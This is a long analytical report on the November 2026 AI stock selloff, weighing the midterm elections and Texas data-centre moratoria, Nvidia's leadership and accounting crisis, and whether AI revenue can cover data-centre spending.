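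The PHLX Semiconductor Index fell 12.25% on 5 November, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Wall Street plunge wipes off $3.2 trillion in market value* (2026). One year of delays cannot justify a fall that large, so investors must have expected the limits to last for years or had other reasons to sell.

### What the winners could do, and when

Neither the new Congress nor the new leaders of Texas could act before January.

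| Who | Powers over data centres | Starting date | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Congress | Hearings, investigations and federal laws | 3 January 2027 | Filibuster in the Senate, presidential veto |
| Governor Hinojosa | Replacing Abbott's orders to state agencies, choosing who chairs the utility and environmental commissions | 19 January 2027 | The state senate must confirm new commissioners |
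| Texas Legislature | New rules for developers, repeal of tax breaks | Meets 12 January 2027 | Most new laws take effect only on 1 September 2027 |

Congress was the smaller threat. Senate opponents can usually block a bill with a filibuster, which takes 60 votes to end, and President Trump could veto anything that passed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. As Scott (2026) points out in *2026 Election Results*, the Democrats' 56 Senate seats are too few to end a filibuster or override a veto. They are also short of 290 votes in the House. Hearings and investigations don't require these supermajorities. On 4 November, Reuters' *AI data center stocks dip, renewables surge after Democrat sweep* (2026) reported that analysts doubted any legislation could meaningfully stall construction.

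A president cannot veto a state's decisions, and some governors had already acted alone. In July, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York used an executive order to impose the first statewide moratorium on large data centres. It applies to projects above 50 megawatts, according to Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026). By August, at least 15 states had considered similar limits, according to the law firm Jones Day's *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban* (2026). Some local governments acted before New York did, including Hill County, south-west of Dallas, which in May banned new data centres in its unincorporated areas for a year (Lee, *Texas county passes 1-year data center construction ban*, 2026).

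Texas already had a pause on election day, ordered by Abbott, a Republican. On 3 August he stopped new data centres from getting approval to connect to the grid until regulators had audited them. On 21 September he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing them permits as well. Hinojosa's campaign website, Gina for Texas' *Data Centers*, called a temporary moratorium "a scam" because Abbott would probably lift it right after the election. Investors who agreed with her would have expected building to resume quickly if he won. The election therefore made a longer pause in Texas more likely, but did not start one. Hinojosa said her own moratorium would apply only to new permits, so companies that already had theirs could keep building.

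### Cause or occasion

President Trump told voters that they alone were to blame for the selloff. News reports that day also linked the selloff to the election. Laidley (2026), in *AI Stock Selloff Gains Steam on Election Fallout*, attributed the fall to uncertainty about data-centre building, and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI wipeout erases post-election rally* (2026) described fears of government-ordered pauses.

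Professional investors mostly gave the election a smaller role in the selloff. AsiaOne's *Analysts and investors react to AI market rout* (2026) collected comments from several of them. Shane Oliver, chief economist of the Australian investment company AMP, thought high valuations had left AI shares vulnerable and that the midterms "provided the trigger". George Boubouras of K2 Asset Management said the selloff had begun months earlier and had now accelerated. Mark Fuchs of Fuchs Capital Partners similarly said the sector had been "repricing downward for well over a month".

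State Street Investment Management agreed that the election had sped up a fall already under way. It noted that chip shares worldwide were down 20% before the vote (Mawson, 2026, *AI rout brewing before Democrats won US mid-terms*). Brian Levitt of the fund manager Invesco called the possible delays a "legitimate new uncertainty", but thought slower building might be healthier.

Fund managers earn fees when clients stay invested, so they have a reason to play down bad news. The World Socialist Web Site, which has no such reason, also called the fear of restrictions more a catalyst than the fundamental cause. The earlier 20% fall in chip shares is better evidence than these opinions because it shows that investors were selling before they knew the election result.

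A defender of the election view could reply that investors had expected the result. Democrats led by 12 points in one national poll in mid-October, and for most of that month AI shares fell while other shares rose, the pattern that fear of data-centre limits would produce. On 2 November, Remsburg (2026) wrote in an investment newsletter article, *The AI Selloff Meets Election Day*, that data centres were on the next day's ballot. But to the extent that investors had expected the result, it should have shocked them less on 5 November.

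### Why the market fell two days after the vote

According to Axios, Democrats did about four points better nationally than the average poll had suggested, and Hinojosa's win in Texas was unexpected. Investors could have prepared for a Democratic House without preparing for a Texas governor who wanted a moratorium.

Data-centre shares began reacting to the election before the market opened on 4 November, when CoreWeave was down 3.8% and IREN was down 3.6%. During the day, the power company Vistra fell 14% and Vertiv, which makes cooling and power equipment, fell 13%, according to Gioino's *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (2026). Microsoft and Amazon rose, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends higher after Democrats win Congress; data centre stocks tumble* (2026).

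This pattern is the best evidence for the election view. Companies that supply new data centres lost value, while two of the companies that pay for them gained. A general loss of confidence in AI would have hurt both groups. Few people noticed the pattern because the S&P 500 rose 1.6% that day. Oil prices had dropped more than 8%, and investors hoped that a divided government would mean steadier policy.

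The elections are a weaker explanation for why the selling became so much worse on 5 November, when there was no new election result. South Korea's main share index had fallen 5.3% overnight. The chip designers Qualcomm and Arm fell after reporting weak results, and oil prices rose again. The Magnificent Seven lost about $1 trillion in market value that day, of which Nvidia accounted for a little over $400 billion. Troise found in *HOW THE MIDTERMS SHOOK UP WALL STREET* that hyperscalers such as Amazon still did better than chipmakers over the week.

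Investors may have needed a day to work out how much construction was at risk in Texas. That would explain the further losses at chipmakers and data-centre companies, but not why the selling spread to companies that had gained from the same news on Wednesday. Charu Chanana, a strategist at the broker Saxo, saw "an element of panic". She said that when many investors hold the same shares, selling can lead to more selling, particularly if some of them have borrowed and have to sell. If so, the election could have started the fall without justifying its size.

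### What happened once the result was known

As the election view predicts, chip shares had their worst day of the selloff on 5 November, when their index fell by more than the 10.7% it lost on 20 November. Nvidia was an exception. It fell 9.3% on 5 November and 14% on 20 November.

The rebound is hard to explain on this view. By 11 November the S&P 500 had regained nearly all of its loss, although Hinojosa was still due to take office in January. *What's really behind Wall Street's post-election whiplash* (Barrett, 2026) reports that part of the recovery on 6 November followed a strong jobs report. Investors may also have decided that the limits would be milder than they had feared, in which case the lasting damage was small. On 13 November the index was 1.7% below its close on 4 November, and rising yields had probably caused some of that decline.

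The larger fall came the following week, when the S&P 500 lost 651 points, compared with 335 on 5 November. The bad news that week was about interest rates and Nvidia's accounting. Abbott's office had cleared the way for Texas permits on 13 November, and the environmental agency was issuing them again by the 16th. AI shares began their worst week just as permits resumed, which is hard to explain if fear of a Texas pause was driving prices. This evidence is not conclusive, because Hinojosa could bring back the pause in January, and analysts at the investment firm TD Cowen thought Abbott's move would lead Democrats to demand a firmer stand from her.

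The election could have contributed indirectly to the second fall. Investors who already doubted that data centres would open on time had less reason to keep chip shares when bad news about Nvidia arrived. Share prices alone cannot show how much this mattered, because the same investors also worried about borrowing costs and high valuations.

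## Nvidia's fall and its leadership crisis

On 8 November, five days after the election, Nvidia's board opened an investigation into the chief executive, Jensen Huang. He resigned on 12 November, and on 20 November Reuters reported that US regulators were examining the company's accounting. Nvidia had been the most valuable listed company in the world, so a crisis there could drag down share indexes, and perhaps other AI stocks, even if nothing else about AI had changed. *Nvidia reverses course, reinstating Jensen Huang as CEO* (Dotson, 2026) quotes a mild version of this view from Jacob Bourne, an analyst at the research firm eMarketer, who thought Huang had become so central to "the broader AI trade" that his departure added uncertainty to an already volatile period.

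### Nvidia's share price

Nvidia closed at a record $238.90 on 5 October, which made the company worth $5.76 trillion, according to *엔비디아, 3.8%만 더 오르면 시총 6조달러 돌파* (정, 2026). The share price had risen about 25% since late July. It kept rising after 28 September, when Nvidia announced plans to buy back another $150 billion of its shares. Early on 6 October it reached $243.37, according to *英伟达再创历史新高，冲击全球首家6万亿美元市值纪录* (金融界, 2026).

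Nvidia's shares did not look expensive on the usual measure, at about 17 times the profit expected over the next 12 months, compared with about 19 times for the S&P 500. Nvidia had also forecast that sales would grow 70% in its financial year ending in January 2028, whereas investors had been expecting 45%. The Singaporean bank DBS was among those who thought these figures were very different from those of the dot-com bubble, according to IT之家's *英伟达美股连续3天创历史新高，本月市值有望冲击6万亿美元* (2026).

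On 20 November Nvidia's shares fell 14.01% to close at $125.53. *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that the shares had fallen for a seventh straight week, their worst since 2008. Nvidia had lost about $2.7 trillion of market value since its peak and was now the world's fourth most valuable company, behind Apple, Microsoft and Alphabet.

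Reports put Nvidia's total fall at 46% or 48%. The fall was 48.4% from the intraday high of $243.37 and 47.5% from the closing high on 5 October, so the choice of high explains only about one percentage point of the difference. A 46% fall would have had to start from about $232, below both highs. The 46% figure may come from dividing the rounded loss of $2.7 trillion by the peak value of $5.86 trillion.

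In the table, prices marked "about" are calculated from reported percentage changes or market values.

| Date | Nvidia's share price | Below the 5 October close |
|---|---|---|
| 5 October | $238.90 | – |
| 5 November | about $182 | 24% |
| 6 November | about $187 | 22% |
| 19 November | about $146 | 39% |
| 20 November | $125.53 | 47% |
| 23 November | about $165 | 31% |
| 3 December | about $151 | 37% |
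| 4 December | about $139 | 42% |

If profit forecasts were unchanged, Nvidia's shares traded at about 9 times expected profits on 20 November, little more than half the S&P 500's multiple. Such a low multiple suggests many investors no longer believed the forecasts.

### Huang's resignation and return

The board first investigated whether Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, an AI cloud company based in Singapore, had broken US law or Nvidia's own policies. US authorities are investigating Megaspeed over suspected breaches of limits on exports of advanced chips to China. US officials also suspect the former executive of working for Chinese intelligence. Both suspicions are unproven. China denies the espionage allegation, and Megaspeed says it operates lawfully, according to AFP's *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026).

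Accounts date Huang's resignation to either 11 or 12 November. The later date has better support: Business Standard's *Nvidia's board made a U-turn on Jensen Huang* (2026) gives it, and it fits the 11 days that Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, spent as interim chief executive. Investors seem to have heard something the evening before. Headlines listed beside 每日经济新闻's *英伟达股价跌幅超过9%* (2026) show the shares falling 4% and then 9% in after-hours trading on 11 November, New York time. Dotson writes that Huang resigned amid reports that the board was discussing plans to replace him.

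Nvidia published its quarterly results on 17 November. Revenue was $115.8 billion, 103% higher than a year earlier, and the company forecast roughly $130 billion for the current quarter. Nvidia (2026) had reported growth of 106% for the previous quarter, on revenue of $96.2 billion. Growth had therefore barely slowed, at least up to late October. Also on 17 November, the board ruled out Huang's return, although he had offered to come back, and The Wall Street Journal reported that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was investigating the company.

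Two days later, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served Nvidia with a subpoena. His office wanted to know whether advanced chips or confidential information had gone to China and whether Nvidia had misled investors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on Nvidia* (2026). *Nvidia hit with California subpoena over Jensen Huang scandal* (Mollman, 2026) notes that a subpoena is not a finding of wrongdoing. At the time, no public evidence showed that Huang had knowingly helped Chinese intelligence or that Nvidia's technology had been improperly transferred.

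On 23 November, Nvidia announced that its directors had voted unanimously to reinstate Huang. The board had ruled out his return six days earlier, Stanciuc (2026) notes in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*. Nvidia said the directors were satisfied with his candour and, after hearing from senior US officials, confident that he posed "no national security risk". President Trump and Vice President JD Vance had personally pressed the board to rehire him, according to an NBC News report cited in Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026). The investigation continued, and Nvidia set up a committee of independent directors to oversee export controls and security risks. That week, S&P Global Ratings said it might downgrade Nvidia's credit rating because Huang's departure and return had exposed weak oversight.

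Huang had agreed to a private interview with House committees on 1 December, and Nvidia's general counsel had agreed to one on 2 December, according to Associated Press' *California attorney general subpoenas Nvidia over chips, former CEO's affair* (2026). On 3 December, Huang testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee. He said he had not told the board about his relationship with the former Megaspeed executive, and he acknowledged that people had smuggled Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026). His testimony establishes that some chips reached China illegally, but not that Nvidia helped or knew at the time.

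The Energy Department had revoked Huang's security clearance when he resigned, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright said on 4 December that there were "no plans" to restore it. Wright described the clearance as limited access for designing computer systems, so Huang may have lost it only because he left his job. But the department did not restore it after he returned, which fits poorly with the board's confidence about security.

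### The accounting question

Very little is public about the SEC's investigation. *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* (Dina, 2026) collects the main reports. The Wall Street Journal reported that the investigation was civil and covered whether Nvidia's disclosures had misled investors. On 20 November Reuters, citing two people briefed on the matter, reported that SEC staff were looking at potential accounting issues. A source told The New York Times that the work was at an early stage and might not lead to charges. Many SEC investigations close without action. Neither Reuters nor the Times could identify the accounting issues, and the SEC declined to comment.

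Both reports mentioned a change in how Nvidia lists its sales by country. Nvidia used to count a sale under the country where it sent the bill, but since last year it has used the country where the buyer has its headquarters. If a California company buys $10 billion of chips through an office in Singapore, the sale now counts under the United States. As a result, Singapore disappeared from the breakdown after revenue booked there grew 70% to $104 billion, according to a Financial Times report that Dina cites. The Times wrote that Nvidia made the change after the newspaper's October 2025 report on Megaspeed.

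The new method moves sales between countries without changing the total. If it is the SEC's only concern, Nvidia's reported profits are probably right, but investors may have known too little about sales of products that could end up in China. Recording fake sales, or recording sales too early, would be much more serious, but no public evidence shows that Nvidia did either. AFP notes that the SEC's investigation may be unrelated to the country breakdown. Investors also worry about Nvidia's investments in its customers, but nobody has established that the SEC is examining those either.

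Nvidia disclosed more on 4 December, when it missed the deadline for its 10-Q, the full quarterly report that US companies must file with the SEC. It usually files the 10-Q on the day it announces results. Three days before the deadline, Kress told a conference that "we do still expect, of course, to be on time", according to *Nvidia acknowledges "material weaknesses in its internal control over financial reporting"* (Bomey, 2026).

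Nvidia blamed "material weaknesses" in its controls, meaning flaws in internal checks that could let a significant accounting error go unnoticed. Senior managers had not reported their relationships as company policy required, and staff had not passed earlier reports about a former executive to the right people. The board's investigation now also covers Huang's relationships with Nvidia employees, a former sales chief's relationship with a sales leader at the server maker Super Micro Computer, and possible breaches of export controls. Nvidia is also re-examining certain shipments in Taiwan and how it accounted for them.

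Nvidia said that the weaknesses in its controls had caused no misstatement in its past financial statements, and it did not withdraw those statements. It did warn investors to stop relying on earlier assurances about its controls, including a report by its auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers.

Outside experts were fairly calm about the delay. Olga Usvyatsky, an accounting specialist, had expected the material weakness, according to MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed* (2026). Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank DA Davidson, thought Nvidia probably needed time to add disclosures after Huang's testimony. He said investors would worry more about restatements (corrections to published accounts). That worry has some basis, because Nvidia last missed a quarterly deadline in September 2006, during a review of its stock options, and later restated its results.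 Nvidia indicated it would file the delayed report by 9 December.

### Nvidia's part in the fall of the S&P 500

A company's contribution to an index's daily move is roughly its weight the day before multiplied by its own percentage move. Nvidia's weight was about 8.5% in early October, but it had fallen much further than the index since then. At the close on 19 November its shares were worth about $3.5 trillion and the S&P 500 about $64 trillion, so its weight was about 5.5%. Its contribution on 20 November was:

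5.5% × 14.0% = 0.77 percentage points

The index fell 3.70% that day, so Nvidia directly caused about a fifth of the fall. The other 499 or so companies caused the remaining 2.93 points, and together their shares fell about 3.1%. Using the October weight would have overstated Nvidia's contribution at 1.2 points.

| Date | Nvidia | Nvidia's weight the day before | Points from Nvidia | S&P 500 | All other shares |
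|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November | −9.3% | 7.0% | −0.65 | −4.4% | −4.0% |
| 20 November | −14.0% | 5.5% | −0.77 | −3.7% | −3.1% |
| 23 November | +31.5% | 4.9% | +1.5 | +4.7% | +3.4% |
| 4 December | −7.8% | 5.5% | −0.43 | −1.5% | −1.1% |

The weights are estimates, but small errors in them would barely change the last column. The S&P 500 would have moved sharply in the same direction on each of these days even without Nvidia.

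Nvidia accounted for about a third of the S&P 500's fall between 6 October and 20 November, or about $2.7 trillion of the roughly $8 trillion lost. The rest of the index fell about 8.4%, so without Nvidia the S&P 500 would not have entered a correction.

The leadership crisis can explain only part of Nvidia's third of the S&P 500's loss. Dotson reports that the shares fell almost 33% after Huang admitted the relationship, which implies a price of about $187 before the crisis. By then Nvidia had already lost about $1.2 trillion in market value. The remaining $1.5 trillion was about 18% of the index's total loss. That is the most the crisis could have taken off the index through Nvidia's own shares, and it assumes that they would otherwise have stopped falling.

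### Whether the crisis hurt other AI stocks

A crisis at Nvidia could also have lowered other companies' share prices, which the calculation above leaves out. Comparing Nvidia with other chipmakers helps test whether it did.

Nvidia lost $448 billion in market value on 5 November, according to Puri. The leadership crisis had not yet begun, and Huang was still in charge. Nvidia fell by a smaller percentage than US chip shares as a whole, so whatever frightened investors that day affected the whole industry.

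The crisis became public over the weekend of 7 and 8 November. In the week that followed, Nvidia fell about 15% while the S&P 500 rose about 2.5%. This contrast is the clearest sign that the crisis hurt Nvidia, and suggests that investors at first saw it as Nvidia's problem alone. But the S&P 500 began a seven-day losing run later that week, on 12 November, the day Huang resigned, though rising Treasury yields may have contributed too.

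In the week of 16 to 20 November, Nvidia lost a little over 20% and the chip index lost 17.1%. On 20 November, AMD, Micron and Broadcom all fell nearly as far as Nvidia. If investors had feared only for Nvidia's management, AMD should have done better, since it competes with Nvidia for the same customers.

Someone who blames Nvidia could argue that the accounting reports raised doubts about the whole industry. Nvidia sells more AI chips than anyone else, so if its sales figures were unreliable, investors had less reason to trust estimates of demand for AI chips. AI stocks fell much further than other shares on the day of the Reuters report, which supports this argument. If so, Nvidia caused much more than a fifth of that day's loss, though it is impossible to tell from share prices how much more.

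The best evidence for the Nvidia view is the jump on 23 November, when Huang's reinstatement added about $950 billion to the company's value and other AI stocks also rose. Some of that gain may have come from the government's support rather than from Huang's skill as a manager. If senior officials had told the board that he was not a security risk, harsh penalties against Nvidia looked less likely. Traders who had bet against the shares may also have had to buy them back.

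The jump took Nvidia to about $165, above its price on 13 November, and more than reversed its worst week since 2008. But the S&P 500 was still 4.3% lower than on 13 November. If Nvidia's troubles had caused most of the index's fall that week, the index should have regained more once Nvidia's shares recovered.

AI stocks fell again the next day and on 4 December, when Nvidia's late filing coincided with news of OpenAI's slow revenue growth. Nvidia pulled the market down more than any other company that day, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026), but AMD and Broadcom fell about as far in percentage terms. Only Nvidia had missed a filing deadline, so fears about OpenAI's spending on chips explain the similar losses better than the filing does. By that day's close, with Huang back in charge, Nvidia had lost about two-thirds of its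 23 November gain.

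## Whether AI revenue can pay for the spending

People who see the selloff as a bursting bubble and people who see it as a correction in a sound boom disagree mainly about whether AI will earn enough to pay for its data centres. AI revenue is still far too low to do so, but it is growing very fast, so the answer depends on how long the growth lasts and how long the chips stay useful.

### How close spending is to $1 trillion

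The latest AI capital spending plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, total at most $828 billion for 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. The often-cited figure of nearly $1 trillion a year is a forecast for 2027, made by Bank of America and the investment bank Evercore, among others.

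Third-quarter reports show how much of the 2026 plan the companies have carried out. The quarterly figures below come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), an analyst's tally of those reports. Microsoft's figure is the four-company total minus the other three companies' figures.

| Company | Spent, July to September | Plan for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | About $220 billion |
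| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | At least $45 billion | About $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
| SpaceX | – | Up to $88 billion |

The four hyperscalers spent over $210 billion in the quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and over $515 billion in the first nine months. To meet their plans, they must spend another $205 billion to $225 billion by the end of December. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion in October, but it blamed late deliveries from other companies, so the cut is not a sign of weaker demand.

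Totals also differ because analysts count different things. In July FactSet expected hyperscalers to spend almost $800 billion in 2026, including certain leases and customers' advance payments, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026). Some of the spending also has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter, and most of the rest presumably went on things like warehouses and delivery.

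Amazon told investors to expect "meaningfully more" spending in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks spending by the four hyperscalers alone will probably reach $1 trillion. On 30 October, after most of these reports, concern about spending and a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel helped push the S&P 500 down 1.8% and cut more than $1 trillion from the market value of companies in the Nasdaq 100. The fall came four days before the midterm elections and more than a week before Nvidia's leadership crisis, so doubts about spending were already moving prices before either event.

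### What AI earns

The clearest measure of AI revenue is what customers pay the two largest independent developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic has disclosed more because it must register with the SEC before selling shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 26 October, and an amended version a week later added third-quarter results. OpenAI is private, and its figures come from people who have seen what it tells investors.

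The table combines figures from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) and *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (Associated Press, 2026). The figures for OpenAI's commitments come from a Wall Street Journal report, as retold in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026).

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
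|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Growth from the second quarter | Almost 50% | About 47% |
| Operating loss | $10.9 billion (adjusted) | $567 million |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | +15% |
| Computing commitments | About $750 billion | $895.4 billion |

OpenAI's adjusted loss leaves out the shares it gives employees, which cost another $2.6 billion in the quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). By adjusted margin, the fairer comparison, OpenAI lost $1.09 for each dollar of revenue while Anthropic made 15 cents, though the companies may not exclude exactly the same costs.

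Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, but $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment related to financing agreements. Its operating results are a better guide to whether selling AI is profitable. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, when it spent $5 billion on short-term computing, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Anthropic probably rented the computing because demand was higher than it had planned for, but the spending used up almost 30% of the quarter's revenue.

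The commitments are promises to buy or lease computing in future years. Anthropic's total $895.4 billion, about 13 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Only $70 billion of that is due within 12 months, which is about a year's revenue at the same rate, and the company's IPO in November raised $81 billion. *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a further $150 billion to $175 billion of expected payments outside the stated total. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic has to pay for the computing, but its customers can leave at any time.

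### Counting each dollar once

Cloud companies also earn money from AI, but adding their revenue to the developers' revenue counts some dollars twice. Suppose a law firm pays Anthropic $100, and Anthropic pays Amazon $60 for computing. Anthropic reports $100 of revenue and Amazon reports $60, for a total of $160, but only $100 came from a customer using AI.

The developers also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes everything customers pay for its models through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some cloud-partner sales. This somewhat understates OpenAI's revenue relative to Anthropic's.

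Together the two developers took in $27 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of about $108 billion. They spent at least $38 billion that quarter, and investors covered the difference. Part of the cloud companies' AI revenue therefore comes from the developers' investors, and that revenue would shrink if the investors stopped funding the developers.

The $108 billion understates AI revenue because it leaves out Google's and Microsoft's own AI products, the companies that rent chips directly, and any extra advertising that AI helps Meta and Google sell. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) told investors that Google's cloud revenue grew 82% in the year to the second quarter, and he credited strong demand for AI. But that figure also covers ordinary storage and computing, and it includes what AI developers pay Google. Amazon expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40% in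 both 2027 and 2028, but that forecast also includes both kinds of revenue.

### How much revenue would be enough

A simple example shows how much $1 trillion of new data centres would need to earn. It uses these assumptions:

- Chips and network equipment cost $650 billion, and buildings and power supply cost $350 billion. Alphabet split its spending this way in the third quarter.
- The buildings last 20 years, and the chips last four, five or six.
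- Electricity, repairs and staff cost $50 billion a year.
- Investors require a return of 10% a year.

The yearly payment that returns an investor's money with interest over an asset's life is the same as for a mortgage:

yearly payment = cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

Here r is the required return and n is the life in years. For chips that last five years, the payment is $650 billion × 0.264, or about $171 billion.

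| Chip life | Chips and networks | Buildings and power | Running costs | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | $205 billion | $41 billion | $50 billion | $296 billion |
| 5 years | $171 billion | $41 billion | $50 billion | $263 billion |
| 6 years | $149 billion | $41 billion | $50 billion | $240 billion |

If the chips last four years instead of six, the data centres need 23% more revenue. Chip life matters more than the cost of capital. Shortening it from five years to four adds $34 billion a year to the revenue needed, while raising the required return from 10% to 12% adds about $15 billion. The totals use unrounded figures.

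These totals are probably too low for the AI industry as a whole, because customers must also pay for the developers' researchers and sales staff, and for taxes. However, some of the equipment will do work unrelated to AI, so AI revenue doesn't have to pay for all of it.

The example covers a single year's spending. If companies spend $1 trillion every year on chips that last five years, the revenue they need rises by $263 billion a year until the first chips wear out, reaching about $1.3 trillion in the fifth year. The developers' $108 billion is far below that, but OpenAI's revenue almost tripled in the year to September and Anthropic's grew even faster. If their combined revenue doubled every year, it would pass the amount needed in the third year, at about $860 billion against $790 billion. If it grew by 50% a year, it would still cover less than two-thirds of the amount needed in the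 fifth year. Both growth rates are guesses, and other AI revenue would cover some of the shortfall. Because the outcome depends so heavily on the growth rate, a few months of slow growth can change what investors will pay for a chipmaker.

Nobody knows how long the newest chips will stay useful. Alphabet says its servers and network equipment generally last six years, and it spreads their cost over that time, which is called depreciation. For $650 billion of equipment, depreciation is $108 billion a year over six years, or $163 billion a year over four. A company that assumes six years for equipment that lasts four overstates its yearly profit by about $54 billion and has to record the loss later.

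A chip can also keep running long after the income it earns stops covering its electricity. The rising rents for old chips that O'Brien described suggest that they are still worth running. In a glut those rents would fall, and six years could then be too long an estimate of useful life, even for chips that work perfectly.

### OpenAI falls behind its targets

The Wall Street Journal report that pushed down AI stocks on 4 December put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, says this was about 20% below the company's internal expectations, which implies a target of around $62 billion. Neither individuals nor businesses had increased their spending as much as OpenAI hoped.

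AI stocks had already fallen on 8 October, two days after the S&P 500's record, on a report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was much lower than investors had believed (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*).

The Journal's sources partly blamed the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. If they are right, some customers may have moved to competitors such as Google, whose newest model was gaining market share at the time, and the industry's total revenue may not have fallen. In that case, shares in companies that supply several developers should have fallen less than shares in companies that depend on OpenAI, yet Broadcom and AMD both lost around 8% on 4 December. Investors seem to have read the report as a warning about demand for AI in general, but it does not support so broad a conclusion.

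Annualized revenue is also a rough measure. Companies usually calculate it by multiplying one month's revenue by 12 or one quarter's by four, and OpenAI would not say which method it uses. Two flat months could reflect price cuts or the timing of large contracts. OpenAI replied that it was in the early stages of realizing the technology's economic potential and that its advertising business was growing quickly. ChatGPT advertising now brings in about $3 billion a year.

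The shortfall matters because OpenAI's plans leave little room for it. Two days before the Journal's report, The Information reported that OpenAI aimed to triple its revenue to more than $100 billion in 2027, according to APA's *US-Börsen (Schluss)* (2026). To take in $100 billion that year while growing at a steady pace, OpenAI would have to raise its annualized revenue from $50 billion in January to about $175 billion in December. Its $750 billion in commitments would come to almost $190 billion a year if spread evenly over four years, though the payments probably start lower and rise.

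OpenAI is in no immediate danger of running out of money. It had more than $130 billion in cash at the end of September, enough for almost three years at the $45 billion it expects to burn in 2026. But it has cut the size of its latest funding round and the valuation it wanted, and it is struggling to raise its current target of $20 billion. Investors may therefore become unwilling to cover its losses before its cash runs out, and its suppliers would then have to expect smaller orders.

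### Whether cheaper AI means more revenue

The break-even example is in dollars, and the price of AI is falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) estimated in September that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of some tasks has fallen faster. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test became 750 times cheaper in less than 18 months, falling from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

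When the price of a given level of AI ability falls 13-fold, the average price customers pay falls much less, because many of them move to newer and better models instead of buying last year's ability at a discount. If the average price also fell 13-fold, revenue from the same work would fall by 92%, and customers would have to use 26 times as much AI to double their spending, but neither outcome is realistic. Cheaper AI also makes new uses worthwhile, such as programs that work for hours on a single task and would once have cost too much to run.

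OpenAI's results are mixed. Its revenue grew by almost half in the third quarter despite "aggressive price cuts", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Customers must therefore have bought far more, but new models and AI agents also helped, so it is hard to attribute the growth to the price cuts alone. Revenue then stopped growing over the next two months.

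Developers benefit from falling costs only if their prices fall more slowly. Meta, which is counting on this, told investors that its AI system Muse is very expensive to run but that it expects to make Muse more than ten times as efficient within a year and eventually profitable. Competition, including from the cheap Chinese models Krugman pointed to, makes it harder for developers to keep such savings. Amazon added to that competition in early December by releasing Ergo, an open model that others can run themselves.

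Data centre owners paid 2026 prices for their chips and must recover that money from customers who can buy cheaper computing in 2028. Computing is getting cheaper partly because of better software, which lets an old chip do more work and can lengthen its useful life, and partly because of better chips, which make the old ones less competitive. Epoch AI's estimate of a 13-fold fall in price combines everything that lowers the price, so it doesn't show which effect is stronger. The estimate is strong evidence that people will use much more AI, but only weak evidence that today's chips will earn back what they cost.

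### Who loses if the revenue falls short

The risk also depends on where the money for the data centres came from. Hyperscalers long paid for them with cash from their other businesses. The four hyperscalers' combined free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, fell to $62 billion over the past 12 months from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter only Microsoft's was positive. Alphabet's was −$9.1 billion, partly because it paid a European fine and built up an inventory of chip systems to sell.

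When a company pays with its own cash and the investment fails, its shareholders lose money but nobody has to go bankrupt. Microsoft took in almost $183 billion from operations in its last financial year, more than its spending plan for 2026. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors, "We can fund this plan." The danger is to suppliers, because a company that spends its own cash can stop whenever it changes its mind. Commitments to future spending are reducing that freedom. By the end of September, Alphabet had promised $924 billion of future purchases and signed another $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun.

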